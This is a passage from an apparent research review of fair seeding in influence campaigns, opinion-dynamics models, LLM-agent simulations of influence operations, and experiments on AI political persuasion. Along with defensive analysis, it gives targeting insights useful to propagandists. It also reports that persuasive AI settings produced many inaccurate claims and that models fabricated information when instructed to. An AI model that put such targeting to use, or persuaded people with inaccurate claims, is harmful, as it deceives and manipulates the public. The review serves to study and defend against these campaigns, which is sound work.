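At α = 0, the logarithm of u_c replaces u_c^α ÷ α. Lower values of α express more aversion to inequality. At α = 0.5, raising a group's adoption from 10% to 20% counts about twice as much as raising an equally large group's from 60% to 70%. Near α = 1, the function counts adopters, and as α goes to negative infinity, it approaches maximin. In the example, the best plan switches from seeding both A hubs to seeding the maximin pair once α drops below about 0.77.

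| Seeds | Adoption in A | Adoption in B | Total adopters | Exposed in A | Exposed in B | Rule that selects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A hubs | 58% | 0% | 7 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 | Maximum adoption; diversity constraints, rounded down |
| Larger A hub and B hub | 33% | 62.5% | 6.5 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 4 | Maximin; welfare with α below 0.77 |
| Smaller A hub and a B follower | 25% | 25% | 4 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 4 | Exactly equal adoption |

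In the last row, adoption is equal across the two groups, but 42% of A is exposed compared with 25% of B. No pair of seeds in this network exposes equal shares of both groups.

Maximin and diversity constraints also make good seeds harder to find, because the returns from adding seeds no longer always diminish. Tsang and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of two people and no ties. If one person in each group is a seed, adding the other member of the first group leaves the lowest share reached in either group at 50%. If both members of the second group are already seeds, the same addition raises that share to 100%. The greedy algorithm therefore loses its 63% guarantee under these rules. It keeps the guarantee for welfare functions, which preserve diminishing returns.

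### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of total adoption that a campaign gives up to satisfy a rule:

price of fairness = 1 − (adoption with the rule ÷ adoption without it)

In the example, maximin reduces expected adoption by about 7%, and exact equality reduces it by 43%. In theory, the loss can be almost 100%. Suppose a hub has 1,000 followers, and two other people are connected only to each other. One person in that pair is a group of one, and everyone else belongs to the other group. With one seed and a 10% adoption probability, seeding the hub yields 101 expected adopters. Maximin requires seeding someone in the isolated pair, which yields 1.1.

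Early tests on small networks found a much lower price of fairness. Tsang and colleagues used four networks of 60 to 70 homeless young people, which researchers had mapped for HIV prevention. With 15 seeds and a 10% adoption probability, standard greedy selection reached almost nobody in the worst-served sexual-orientation group. Their algorithm for diversity constraints reduced violations by roughly 55–65%. Converting their ratios into shares of adoption lost gives a loss of about 5–13% across the two rules. But 15 seeds make up more than a fifth of such a network, so including every group is easier. In simulated networks of 500 people from California's Antelope Valley, with 25 seeds, maximin across geographic regions reduced adoption by more than 28%.

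Rahmattalabi and colleagues found larger losses in adoption from fairness constraints when they planned landslide preparation in Sitka, Alaska. They divided 5,940 residents into 16 communities by age, politics and how long they had lived there. Since nobody had mapped the town's social network, they generated one from interviews and voter lists. Maximin reduced adoption by more than 40% at some budgets. By varying α, they could narrow the gap between the best- and worst-served communities to 4 points while losing 36% of adoption, or leave it at 26 points while losing 5%. In separate simulations, differences in how well connected the groups were increased the loss by up to 25%, and differences in group size increased it by less than 4%.

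*Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (Rui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) made maximin practical on much larger networks. Its method first runs the fast sampling algorithm IMM once for each group, counting only adopters in that group, to produce a ranked list of seeds. A group's list can include seeds from other groups if they reach it well. The method then combines the lists in one of two ways. The first takes seeds from each list in turn, which guarantees the worst-off group roughly 63% of the best possible share, less ε, divided by the number of groups. The second compares the top remaining candidate on each list and picks the one that leaves the worst-off group with the largest share. The second usually performed better, but its guarantee applies only when no ties connect the groups.

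The table gives the price of fairness for the second version in seven networks, two of which the researchers divided into groups in two ways.

| Network | Groups | Ties that cross groups | Price with 10 seeds | Price with 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope Valley, 500 people | Gender, 51% and 49% | 19% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Enzymes, 19,600 nodes | Three types, smallest 2.3% | 33% | 14.4% | 11.4% |
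| Proteins, 43,500 nodes | Three types, smallest 3.2% | 34% | 21.9% | 14.7% |
| University of Vermont Facebook, 7,300 people | Faculty 12%, students 88% | 12% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| University of Vermont Facebook, 7,300 people | Seniors 40%, juniors 60% | 25% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| UC Santa Cruz Facebook, 8,900 people | Faculty 10%, students 90% | 11% | −0.4% | 1.7% |
| UC Santa Cruz Facebook, 8,900 people | Gender, 45% and 55% | 50% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
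| Gowalla, 196,600 people | Check-in users or not, 54.5% and 45.5% | 42% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Twitch, 168,100 people | Age, 47% and 53% | 45% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The price of fairness was highest in the enzyme and protein networks, which are not social networks. Among people, it never exceeded about 4%. Including even the faculty groups, with 10–12% of members, reduced total reach only slightly, because the Facebook networks were dense enough that ordinary reach-maximizing seeds already spread the message to them. The negative figure means the fair seeds produced slightly more adopters than IMM's, which is possible because IMM only approximates the best plan.

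These small losses in reach may not hold for societies with many separate communities. Each social network in the table has only two groups, while Sitka had 16, and at least one poorly connected group is more likely among 16. The loss also depends on the algorithm. On the protein network with 10 seeds, an older greedy method for maximin reduced reach by 35% instead of 22%.

People also communicate in group chats and classrooms, where one message reaches several people at once. In *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs*, Abhelakh, Mao and Wang (2026) represented such settings as hypergraphs, networks in which one tie can join more than two people. They measured disparity as the average distance between a group's adoption share and the overall share, weighted by group size. In the sixteen-person example, this measure falls from 0.22 under the original plan to 0.11 under maximin.

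The fair algorithm adds one seed at a time and balances the estimated gain in adoption against the estimated disparity. In seven hypergraphs of 242 to 1,234 people, it reduced disparity by 24.3% on average compared with a leading reach-maximizing method, with similar total adoption. The groups were clusters that an algorithm had found in the network, so the result might not hold for groups defined by race or age. A method can also have low disparity because it spreads less. In a network of people who answered algebra questions online, seeding those with the most ties gave less disparity than the fair algorithm but only about half the spread.

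### Fair seeds and fair outcomes

A campaign can share its seeds equally between groups and still affect them unequally. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (Du, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fairness in how seeds are allocated from fairness in who benefits. In its simplest example, all three members of group A know one another, while group B has two connected people and one who is isolated. Each seed gives one unit of benefit to itself and to each contact. With one seed in A and one in B's connected pair, everyone in A benefits, but the isolated person in B gets nothing. Making that person a seed as well equalizes the outcomes, but B then has two seeds to A's one. No set of seeds in this network gives the groups both equal numbers of seeds and equal outcomes.

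Larger networks offer more choices of seeds. Du and colleagues tested seed selection on 1.6 million users of the social network Pokec, with 1% of users as seeds. Each seed scored 1, and every user scored another 0.3 for each contact who was a seed, so the score is closer to a weighted count of exposures than to adoption. When men and women had equal shares of seeds and the seeds were the best-connected users in each group, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.1. Choosing different people, with the same number of seeds from each group, almost eliminated the difference and kept 99.1% of the total score.

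On synthetic networks where one group had much denser ties, no selection with equal seed shares could close the gap between groups. Nearly all of the gap disappeared if a person's score depended on the fraction of their contacts who were seeds, instead of the number. Du and colleagues also simulated cascades, in which near-equal seed shares left a clear adoption gap in three of four networks when the adoption probability was 5%, and in none when it was 1%. Even a balanced list of seeds is therefore weak evidence of which group a campaign affected most.

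### When exposure is harmful

All these rules assume that getting the message is a good thing. Fish and colleagues make this explicit by considering only rules under which, other things equal, raising someone's chance of receiving information "is never undesirable".

Suppose the message to the sixteen people is a false report that their polling station has closed. The reach-maximizing plan exposes all 12 members of A and no one in B. The "fair" plan exposes 7 members of A and all four members of B. Its 7% price of fairness is now a benefit, because on average 0.5 fewer people believe the report. One fewer person also sees it. But everyone in B is worse off than under the reach-maximizing plan.

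Reversing maximin does not justify the fair plan when adoption is harmful. The worst-off group is then the one with the highest share of believers, so a rule that protects this group should make the highest share as small as possible. That share is 58% under the reach-maximizing plan and 62.5% under the fair one, so the reversed rule selects the reach-maximizing plan, which maximin rejected.

An operator has no obvious reason to be fair to the people it deceives, but one that wanted to reach every community would face much the same problem as a health worker. The choice of fairness standard matters more to those who judge a campaign or defend people from it. Suppose a campaign has picked the larger A hub and the B hub as seeds, and the platform can stop only one of them from seeing and sharing the report.

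| Seed the platform stops | People still exposed | Group exposure gap | Harm if each B exposure counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger A hub | 4, all in B | 100 points | 8 |
| B hub | 7, all in A | 58 points | 7 |

A defender who wants to minimize total harm should stop the A hub, because that leaves fewer people exposed. This standard counts everyone equally, and exposing more people can never improve the score. But like reach-maximizing seeding, it can leave a small group unprotected when the budget is small, because protecting a large, well-connected group usually prevents the most exposures.

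Equal exposure favours stopping the B hub. This standard can be applied without judging who is vulnerable, and a large gap between groups may indicate targeting. However, the easiest way to close a gap may be to expose more people. If the campaign added the smaller A hub as a third seed, all sixteen people would see the false report and the gap would be zero. Equal exposure is useful for comparing campaigns that do similar total harm, but it cannot be the only standard.

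The third option is to minimize a weighted total:

harm = sum over groups of (weight of group × number of members exposed)

If exposing a member of B does more than 1.75 times as much harm as exposing a member of A, the defender should stop the B hub. That could be true if B's members had no other source of news about the election and so could not check the report. Likewise, in the original choice between plans, the "fair" plan is more harmful once the weight exceeds 1.25. The weights are hard to justify, however. Raising the weight from 1.7 to 1.8 switches the defender from protecting A to protecting B, and evidence about vulnerability will rarely be precise enough to decide between those values.

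A weighted total still seems the best of the three standards. It includes the simple total as a special case, can give priority to a small group, and never rewards extra exposure. Reporting the result for several weights would show how much the conclusion depends on them, and an audit could also report the exposure gap. None of the three standards accounts for repetition. Their formulas count each person once, so a group whose members each see a false claim fifty times would score the same as one whose members each see it once. Fish and colleagues also leave out the effect of receiving information more than once.

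### Blocking a harmful message fairly

Most research on fairness concerns spreading messages. In their survey, Saxena and colleagues treated fairness in blocking harmful messages as a concept researchers had yet to define.

Zehmakan and Maurya (2023), in *Mitigating Misinformation Spreading in Social Networks Via Edge Blocking*, studied how to minimize the total spread of misinformation by blocking a fixed number of ties. Finding the best ties to block is computationally hard, so they proposed a method that identifies well-connected communities and blocks the ties between them. On several real social networks, this method limited the spread significantly better than earlier methods, most of which relied on centrality.

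This approach mainly helps communities that the message has not yet entered. In the version of the sixteen-person example where the B hub follows one person in A, a campaign that seeds both A hubs reaches an average of 1.25 of B's four members. Cutting the one tie between the groups reduces that to zero and leaves A's exposure unchanged, so the exposure gap widens from 69 points to 100. A defender who judged the measure by the gap alone would reject it, even though it lowers total exposure and nobody sees more of the campaign.

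A platform can respond to a message by spreading accurate information instead of blocking it. *Socially Fair Mitigation of Misinformation on Social Networks via Constraint Stochastic Optimization* (2022) considers a fixed budget for incentives that encourage users to share such information. If misinformation has reached all users about equally, an even split of the budget is in theory the fairest. The more uneven the exposure, the harder it is to get the desired result with an even split. In the sixteen-person example, an even split per person would give group B 25% of the budget. Under the maximin plan, B has 36% of the exposed people, so a split based on exposure would give it more. Under the original plan, B would get the same 25% from an even split even though no one in the group had seen the message.

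Sharing help according to exposure avoids the levelling-down problem, because nobody can improve the result by exposing more people. It requires a defender to know who has seen the message, while cutting ties between communities requires only a map of the network. But cutting ties also blocks useful information, and total spread does not measure that loss. The tie that carries the false report to B would also carry job advertisements and landslide warnings, and in this example it is the only one B has.

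## Models and simulations of campaigns that aim to change opinions

The best targets for a campaign that aims to change opinions depend on what people believe and how they revise their beliefs, as well as on who talks to whom. Such a campaign gains little from exposing a well-connected person who already agrees with its message, although that person would be an excellent seed under seeding algorithms, which count adopters. Economists have used mathematical models to work out how beliefs affect the choice of targets. More recently, several groups have used language models to simulate whole campaigns.

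### Three people and one campaign

Many models of opinion change use an averaging rule named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs they hear. Vohra (2025), in *Strategic Influencers and the Shaping of Beliefs*, adds outside sources such as news sites:

new belief = (1 − α) × average belief of contacts + α × average outside message

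Here α is the share of attention a person gives to outside sources. Beliefs run from 0 to 1, and the campaign promotes 1. Without a campaign, the outside messages match the person's starting belief, because people tend to read like-minded media. A campaign that targets someone replaces some of those messages with its own.

Suppose Ruth talks to Tom and Ann, who don't talk to each other. Ruth starts at 0.8, Tom at 0.5 and Ann at 0.2, and all three give half their attention to outside sources. After one round without a campaign, Ann is at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the campaign takes half of her outside attention, her outside messages average 0.6 and she moves to 0.7 instead. Repeating the calculation until beliefs settle gives these results:

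| Person targeted | Final average belief | Gap between highest and lowest belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Ruth | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tom | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Ann | 0.66 | 0.11 |

A campaign that aims only to spread a message would start with Ruth, who can pass it to both of the others. A campaign to raise the average belief should target Ann, who has the furthest to move. Tom is the best target if the aim is to divide the group, because raising his belief leaves Ann on her own. Targeting Ann also raises Ruth's final belief from 0.65 to 0.72, although the campaign never contacts Ruth.

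### Opponents, supporters and rivals

In Vohra's model, the gain from winning a given share of someone's outside attention is proportional to

q × (1 − b)

where b is the person's starting belief and q measures how strongly the outside messages they receive affect everyone's final belief. In the example, q is 1.33 for Ruth and 0.83 for the other two, so the values are 0.27 for Ruth, 0.42 for Tom and 0.67 for Ann. Ruth would be a better target than Ann only if she started below 0.5. A campaign without a rival therefore prefers central people who are biased against it, and spends nothing on people who already agree completely.

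Vohra also finds from the formula that strategic targeting helps a campaign most in a star network, where one person is connected to everyone else, and least in a network where everyone talks to everyone. If everyone talks to everyone and starts with the same beliefs, the campaign does best by dividing its budget equally. AI agents that mapped social networks would therefore give a campaign a larger advantage in communities with a few dominant voices.

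A rival campaign that pushes opinions toward 0 can change who is worth targeting. If everyone starts undecided at 0.5, both sides still spend more on central people under a broad class of assumptions. If people have different biases, whom each side targets depends on how spending affects attention. Under a standard rule, a campaign's share of a person's attention is its spending on them divided by the sum of both sides' spending on them and a small constant. If the constant is 0.2 and each side has one supporter, both equally influential, each side spends 60% of its budget on the other side's supporter and 40% on its own.

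Another rule represents audiences that are tired of advertising. Each side starts with 50% of a person's attention. If one side spent its whole budget on that person and the rival spent nothing, the first side's share would rise only to 57%, but the rival's would fall to 29%. The remaining 14% would return to the person's usual sources. That helps the first side if the person is one of its supporters, because those sources already agree with it. Under this rule, each side spends more on protecting its base. Heavy exposure among committed partisans may therefore be a sensible defence against a rival, and an auditor shouldn't assume that the campaign chose its targets badly.

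These results depend on people being fairly naive. Under the averaging rule, they don't notice when several contacts repeat the same information. Vohra defends the rule with experimental evidence on how people learn from their contacts, but considers the model best suited to issues that people already know about.

### Propaganda that people choose to follow

*Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* (Sonin, 2025) models a case in which people know that propaganda is biased and ignore it unless it tells them something useful. Some of the results first appeared in *Persuasion on Networks*, an earlier paper by Sonin and Georgy Egorov.

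Suppose a leader has a 40% chance of being competent, and people support the leader only if they think that chance is at least 50%. State news always praises a competent leader. It also praises an incompetent one with a fixed probability, called the slant, which people know. Following the news lowers a person's utility by 0.1, and making the right choice raises it by 1. For someone with no other source, the news is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × slant, so they follow it only if the slant is at most 50%.

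Now put Ruth, Tom and Ann in this situation, and let news pass along each of the two ties with probability 0.5. Anyone who might hear the news free from a friend has less reason to pay for it, so the leader must make it more truthful to keep them as a follower. The model's rules give these results:

| Who follows the news directly | Highest possible slant | Expected number informed | Expected supporters |
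|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 1.75 | 1.23 |
| Ruth | 50% | 2 | 1.40 |
| Ruth and Ann | 33% | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| Tom and Ann | 44% | 2.75 | 1.83 |
| All three | 0% | 3 | 1.20 |

The leader does best by targeting the two peripheral people, Ann and Tom. Each can hear the other's news only through Ruth, which happens a quarter of the time, so both will still pay for fairly slanted news. Ruth has a 75% chance of hearing the news for free from at least one of them. To make her a paying follower as well, the leader would have to stop lying altogether, which would inform the most people but win the fewest supporters.

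For the same reason, propaganda works best when news almost never passes between people or almost always does. With two people and the same numbers, the leader expects 1.4 supporters at either extreme, but about 1.1 when news passes between them 59% of the time.

The case for targeting peripheral people depends on the news taking time or money to follow. If it took neither, nobody would have reason to rely on friends, and the leader could reach everyone directly at the maximum slant. Unrequested posts in a social media feed come closer to this than a newspaper subscription does, although reading them still takes time. People in the model also know who is sending the message and how slanted it is, while an influence operation hides both. The result therefore applies better to open state propaganda than to covert accounts.

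Adding communication ties to a group can make it easier to manipulate, so the number of ties alone does not show how vulnerable the group is. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) models a company that needs at least five of nine clients to adopt a product that is good with probability one third. The company sends each client a private recommendation, and clients can see the recommendations their direct contacts receive. If the clients don't communicate, the company can succeed 93% of the time, partly by recommending a bad product to only five of them at once. If four separate pairs of clients communicate, this falls to 89%, because contradictory recommendations reveal that the product is bad. Connecting the clients in a circle more than doubles the number of ties but raises the company's chances back to 93%. If everyone communicates with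 everyone, they fall to 67%.

*Persuasion in Networks* (2024) suggests that a sender who chooses the first recipients by their beliefs and position in the network might reach sceptics more often than believers, which a public broadcast can't do. In a network, people who hear nothing can't tell whether the sender stayed silent or the message never reached them. It is unclear when this approach works, since believers and sceptics may share what they hear with each other.

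### Why extreme people might see less

Li and Solimine (2025), in *Coarse targeting in social networks*, consider a planner, such as a health agency, that wants to counter misinformation. The planner sends everyone the same message and chooses only how much each person is exposed to it. It tries to keep opinions close to its goal over the whole period, and large differences count disproportionately.

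If people don't communicate, the planner should give the most exposure to those with the most extreme views. If everyone listens equally to everyone, only the average opinion matters, so equal exposure is enough. Between these cases, an extreme person should get more exposure if they are stubborn and their views persist locally, but may get less if their neighbours adopt those views and spread them further. In that case, the planner can gain more by exposing moderates who have ties to isolated groups that disagree. A person's centrality in the network still matters, but even when everyone listens to one leader, targeting only that leader is not the best plan.

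To illustrate this, Li and Solimine treated each US state as one person, with Facebook friendships as ties and survey data as opinions on climate change. California and Texas were about equally central, but the planner gave Texas much more exposure. Michigan and South Carolina, which had relatively moderate opinions, also got more exposure than they would have based on centrality alone, while the more extreme Utah and Idaho got less. These results are calculations of what a planner should do, and state averages hide large differences between residents.

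In Vohra's model, the campaign prefers to target people who strongly disagree with it, because their usual media keep pulling them back and only the final average opinion counts. The planner in Li and Solimine's model doesn't face this permanent opposition and benefits from making opinions converge quickly. The planner's goal doesn't have to be true in their model, so a propagandist limited to one message would face the same problem. AI could remove that limit by writing a different message for each person, but a single message does just as well in a network where everyone is equally central and has the same initial opinion.

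### People who ignore distant views

Averaging models assume that a message can pull people toward it however much they disagree with it. Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, instead use a bounded confidence model, in which people respond only to opinions within a fixed distance ε of their own:

pull of an account = posting rate × ω × difference in opinion, if the difference is at most ε; otherwise 0

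Here ω is the strength of persuasion, and a person's opinion changes at a rate equal to the sum of these pulls. If ε is 0.4, a campaign that posts messages at 1 can't directly influence Tom at 0.5 or Ann at 0.2, even though Ann was the best target under the averaging rule. It can directly influence only Ruth, who mostly agrees already. Ruth can still influence Tom at first, but if the campaign pulls her above 0.9 before Tom's opinion changes, she will no longer influence him.

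Chen and Zaman calculate that a campaign should begin near its audience's opinions and shift its message gradually. In simulations on real Twitter networks, this changed average opinion more than standard approaches did, and it could increase or reduce polarization. The targets stay the same throughout, so the same people would be exposed repeatedly. But the model assumes bounded confidence, meaning that simulated users respond only to opinions close to their own. If real people respond to arguments far from their own views, the case for a gradual approach is weaker.

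People's habits can also cause repeated exposure. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) simulates 50 agents who gossip about one another's honesty, without using language models. One influencer is completely dishonest and tries to convince the others that it is honest. Agents prefer to discuss those they have often heard from or about, so twice as much past contact makes someone about nine times as likely to come up. Early exposure can therefore bring a central influencer more exposure. When agents chose at random whom to discuss, its influence collapsed in sparse, dense and small-world networks.

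### How far simulated AI campaigns reach

Newer simulations use language models for some or all of what users write and do. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, including Schroeder and Cha, 2026) simulated a platform with 10,000 ordinary users, called civilians, and 1,000 campaign accounts, called operators. In one set of simulations, the operators promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and in another they tried to reduce trust in public institutions. The team ran each set 13 times and compared every run with a matching run without a campaign.

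The simulator records an exposure when a civilian encounters an item in a feed or by another route and the encounter meets the measurement criteria. In both sets, which covered different topics, about 49.4% of civilians had a recorded interaction involving an operator. Reach therefore probably depended more on the network and the operators' activity than on what they wrote.

*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) compared three tactics on networks of 1,000 agents. It varied the share of attackers from 0% to 45% and ran each setting five times. It defined reach as the share of ordinary users who read at least one message from an attacker.

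| Tactic | Reach | Effect on simulated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a new narrative | Low and variable with few attackers; above 80% when attackers are 30% of accounts | Increases agreement only with many attackers |
| Amplifying a popular narrative | Usually above 80%, even with 4% attackers | Small gain over the trend without attackers |
| Replying with counter-messages | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% attackers | Reverses the trend without attackers |

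The two tactics that joined existing conversations reached most users with only about 40 accounts. Counter-messaging changed beliefs most, but each tactic addressed a different topic, which may explain part of the difference. Agreement with the amplified narrative was rising even without attackers, which may have left less room for amplification to have an effect.

These reach figures are hard to compare with those from *IO Factory*, where campaign accounts made up a larger share of the total but reached only half the civilians, because the platforms and the definitions of contact differ. Reach also doesn't measure how concentrated exposure is, even when it is close to 100%.

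### Supporters, opponents and second-hand exposure

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), ten campaign agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag to 20 politically sympathetic and 20 politically opposed users. The researchers counted a user as exposed to one of the campaign's hashtag posts if the user engaged with it, or if it appeared in the user's feed after they followed a campaign agent. This misses recommended posts from accounts that the user didn't follow.

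More than 80% of the sympathetic users posted or reshared the hashtag within ten exposures, while opposed users needed substantially more. To get both groups to spread its hashtag, a campaign would therefore have to show it to opposed users more often.

The researchers also varied how well the campaign agents could coordinate, with three runs for each setting. Some agents knew only their goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some held regular strategy discussions. Agents that knew their teammates coordinated almost as much as those that held discussions. Better coordination produced more engagement but did not broaden the audience. From the least to the most organized setting, ordinary users' reshares rose from 0.75 to 1.19 per campaign post, while a measure of how evenly engagement was spread across the audience barely changed, at 0.62 and 0.61 on a scale where 1 means perfectly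 even.

Ordinary users can also pass a campaign's message on to others. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) distinguishes between content that users receive directly from a persuader and content that another user passes on. Its 4,400 runs used five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts, 55 policy statements and four language models. The persuader always occupied the most-followed account. In half the runs, an opposing persuader occupied an account relatively far from the first.

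With two persuaders, each direct exposure to a persuader's message was associated with a small belief change toward that persuader in all four models. Over ten rounds, these changes added up to about 0.16–0.26 toward the first persuader and 0.22–0.32 toward the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Second-hand exposure to the second persuader's message was associated with a smaller cumulative change of about 0.02–0.05. An audit that counted only posts from the campaign's own accounts would miss this second-hand exposure.

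With one persuader, the number of exposures had no consistent relationship with belief change. Yet 53% of the users played by GPT-4o, one of the models, moved at least 0.1 toward the persuader's side and ended up on it. Something other than the amount of exposure in each round must explain much of that movement. With two persuaders, exposure and belief change were correlated, but the researchers did not randomly assign exposure, so the correlation does not establish that exposure caused the change.

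### Exposure by network position

None of the four simulations with language models reports in its main results whether central users see more of a campaign than peripheral ones. Two break exposure down in other useful ways, and two report only overall figures.

| Simulation | Size | How it divides exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Olejnik and colleagues | 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators | Overall totals and averages |
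| Buitrago López and colleagues | 1,000 agents | Overall share reached |
| Orlando and colleagues | 40 ordinary users and 10 campaign agents | Sympathetic or opposed users |
| *Belief Cascades* | 18–42 agents | Direct or second-hand; results also compared across networks |

*Belief Cascades* comes closest to studying the effect of position, but its design prevents a clear answer. The persuader's place in the network is fixed, so there is no comparison with a peripheral starting point. Users closer to the persuader also start with more favourable beliefs, so the effect of position can't be separated from that of prior agreement. With one persuader, only 22–52% of users in the densest network moved toward the persuader, compared with 69–83% in the sparser networks. With two persuaders, the dense network had the larger share of users moving toward the first, but the paper tests only one dense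 network.

Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the attackers' position in the network. *IO Factory* already records each civilian's exposures and place in the network, so its creators could calculate how exposure varies with number of ties. The result would still depend on the feed rules they chose.

### What simulated belief change measures

On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns in *IO Factory* increased trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and reduced trust in public institutions by 0.336, all relative to runs without a campaign. These differences are statistically significant, so more runs of the same simulator would probably produce similar results, but a real campaign might not.

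After each exposure, a language model judges the content, and a formula turns the judgment into a belief change:

change = persuasiveness × trust in source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

The designers choose the update rate. If they doubled it, each exposure to the same messages would change the same audience's beliefs twice as much, unless a belief reached the end of the scale. Olejnik and colleagues therefore say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

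Replacing the formula with a language model's answers doesn't solve the problem. Buitrago López and colleagues gave a model a user's profile and the posts that user had read, then asked it whether a statement was true. The answers are the model's predictions of how such a person would respond. Real people may skim the posts, distrust the account or forget the message by the next day.

The answers can also reflect the model's own tendencies. In *Belief Cascades*, when two persuaders competed, average beliefs on each topic ended close to the answer the same model gave without any persona, posts or network. The study did not compare its results with data on human persuasion. Forecasting real opinion change would require knowing how much an AI-written message changes a human reader's opinion, and *IO Factory* takes that quantity as an input.

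## Experiments on how AI messages and targeting change minds

Randomized experiments can measure how much AI-written messages change people's opinions. Researchers assign some people to talk with an AI model that argues for one side and others to a control group, then compare the two groups' opinions. An operator deciding whom to reach would also want to know how much the effect varies between people, because careful selection helps only if some people's opinions change much more than others'.

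### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in the UK with 19 language models and 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and the number of individuals was 42,357. Each participant rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side, relative to the control group.

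A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved readers' views 6–7 points, about two thirds as far as a conversation with the same model. The result for messages is the better guide to posts in a feed, where few people would spend nine minutes arguing with an account. After conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

How developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect, while using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added only about 1.6 points. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Even a small open model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model picked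 the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, so an operator doesn't need the most advanced models.

The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings moves people 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims are inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims were probably a by-product, because when the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

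The benefit of asking for facts depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and two US policy issues. A similar instruction appeared to help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. These figures aren't comparable with the UK ones because they measure the share of people who agree with the model's side, which counts a move from mild opposition to mild support but misses larger moves that stay on one side.

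In one paper's first experiment, conversations with AI models raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30–60 seconds. The models typically wrote about 600 words, which take longer to read than the video takes to watch, so the video may have raised support more per minute.

AI conversations can affect what people do as well as the opinions they state. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that these conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour.

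### Candidates and ballot measures

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments around real elections. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect in the 2024 US presidential race at 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, with about a third of it remaining after a month. In Canada and Poland, people moved about 5 points toward the candidate the model supported. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, some effects exceeded 10 points.

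Voters probably had firmer views on Kamala Harris and Donald Trump than on psychedelics. If that explains the difference, a campaign might gain more by choosing an unfamiliar topic than by targeting susceptible people.

### Tailoring the message to the person

Personalization changes the message to suit the person, while selection changes who receives it. Suppose every message moves Maria 12 points and Paul 4. Tailoring the message to each of them wouldn't help a campaign, since all messages work equally well on a given person, but reaching Maria instead of Paul would triple the effect.

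Hackenburg and colleagues personalized conversations in three ways: by putting the participant's initial rating and reasons into the model's instructions, by training models on conversations that included personal details, or by having a second model use those details to choose replies. The details included age, gender, education, party and political knowledge. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. The researchers take this as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to different messages. But people could still differ in how far they move regardless of the message, as with Maria and Paul.

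The Polish experiment by Lin and colleagues had similar results. It compared people who talked to a model supporting one candidate with people who talked to a model supporting the opponent. After adjustment for initial preferences, the two groups ended 9.9 points apart with the standard instructions, 8.4 without personalization, and 2.2 when the models avoided facts and evidence. The drop from removing personalization could easily be due to chance.

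In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a gain that seemed much larger. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with human opponents who lacked it. When GPT-4 also lacked the information, the increase was 22%, which could be due to chance. Having the information did not make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

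The paper originally described personalized GPT-4 as significantly more persuasive than the non-personalized version. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. Their corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%. With so much uncertainty, only an estimate of about 53% or more would have been significant. The study is therefore compatible with either a very small or a large benefit from personalization.

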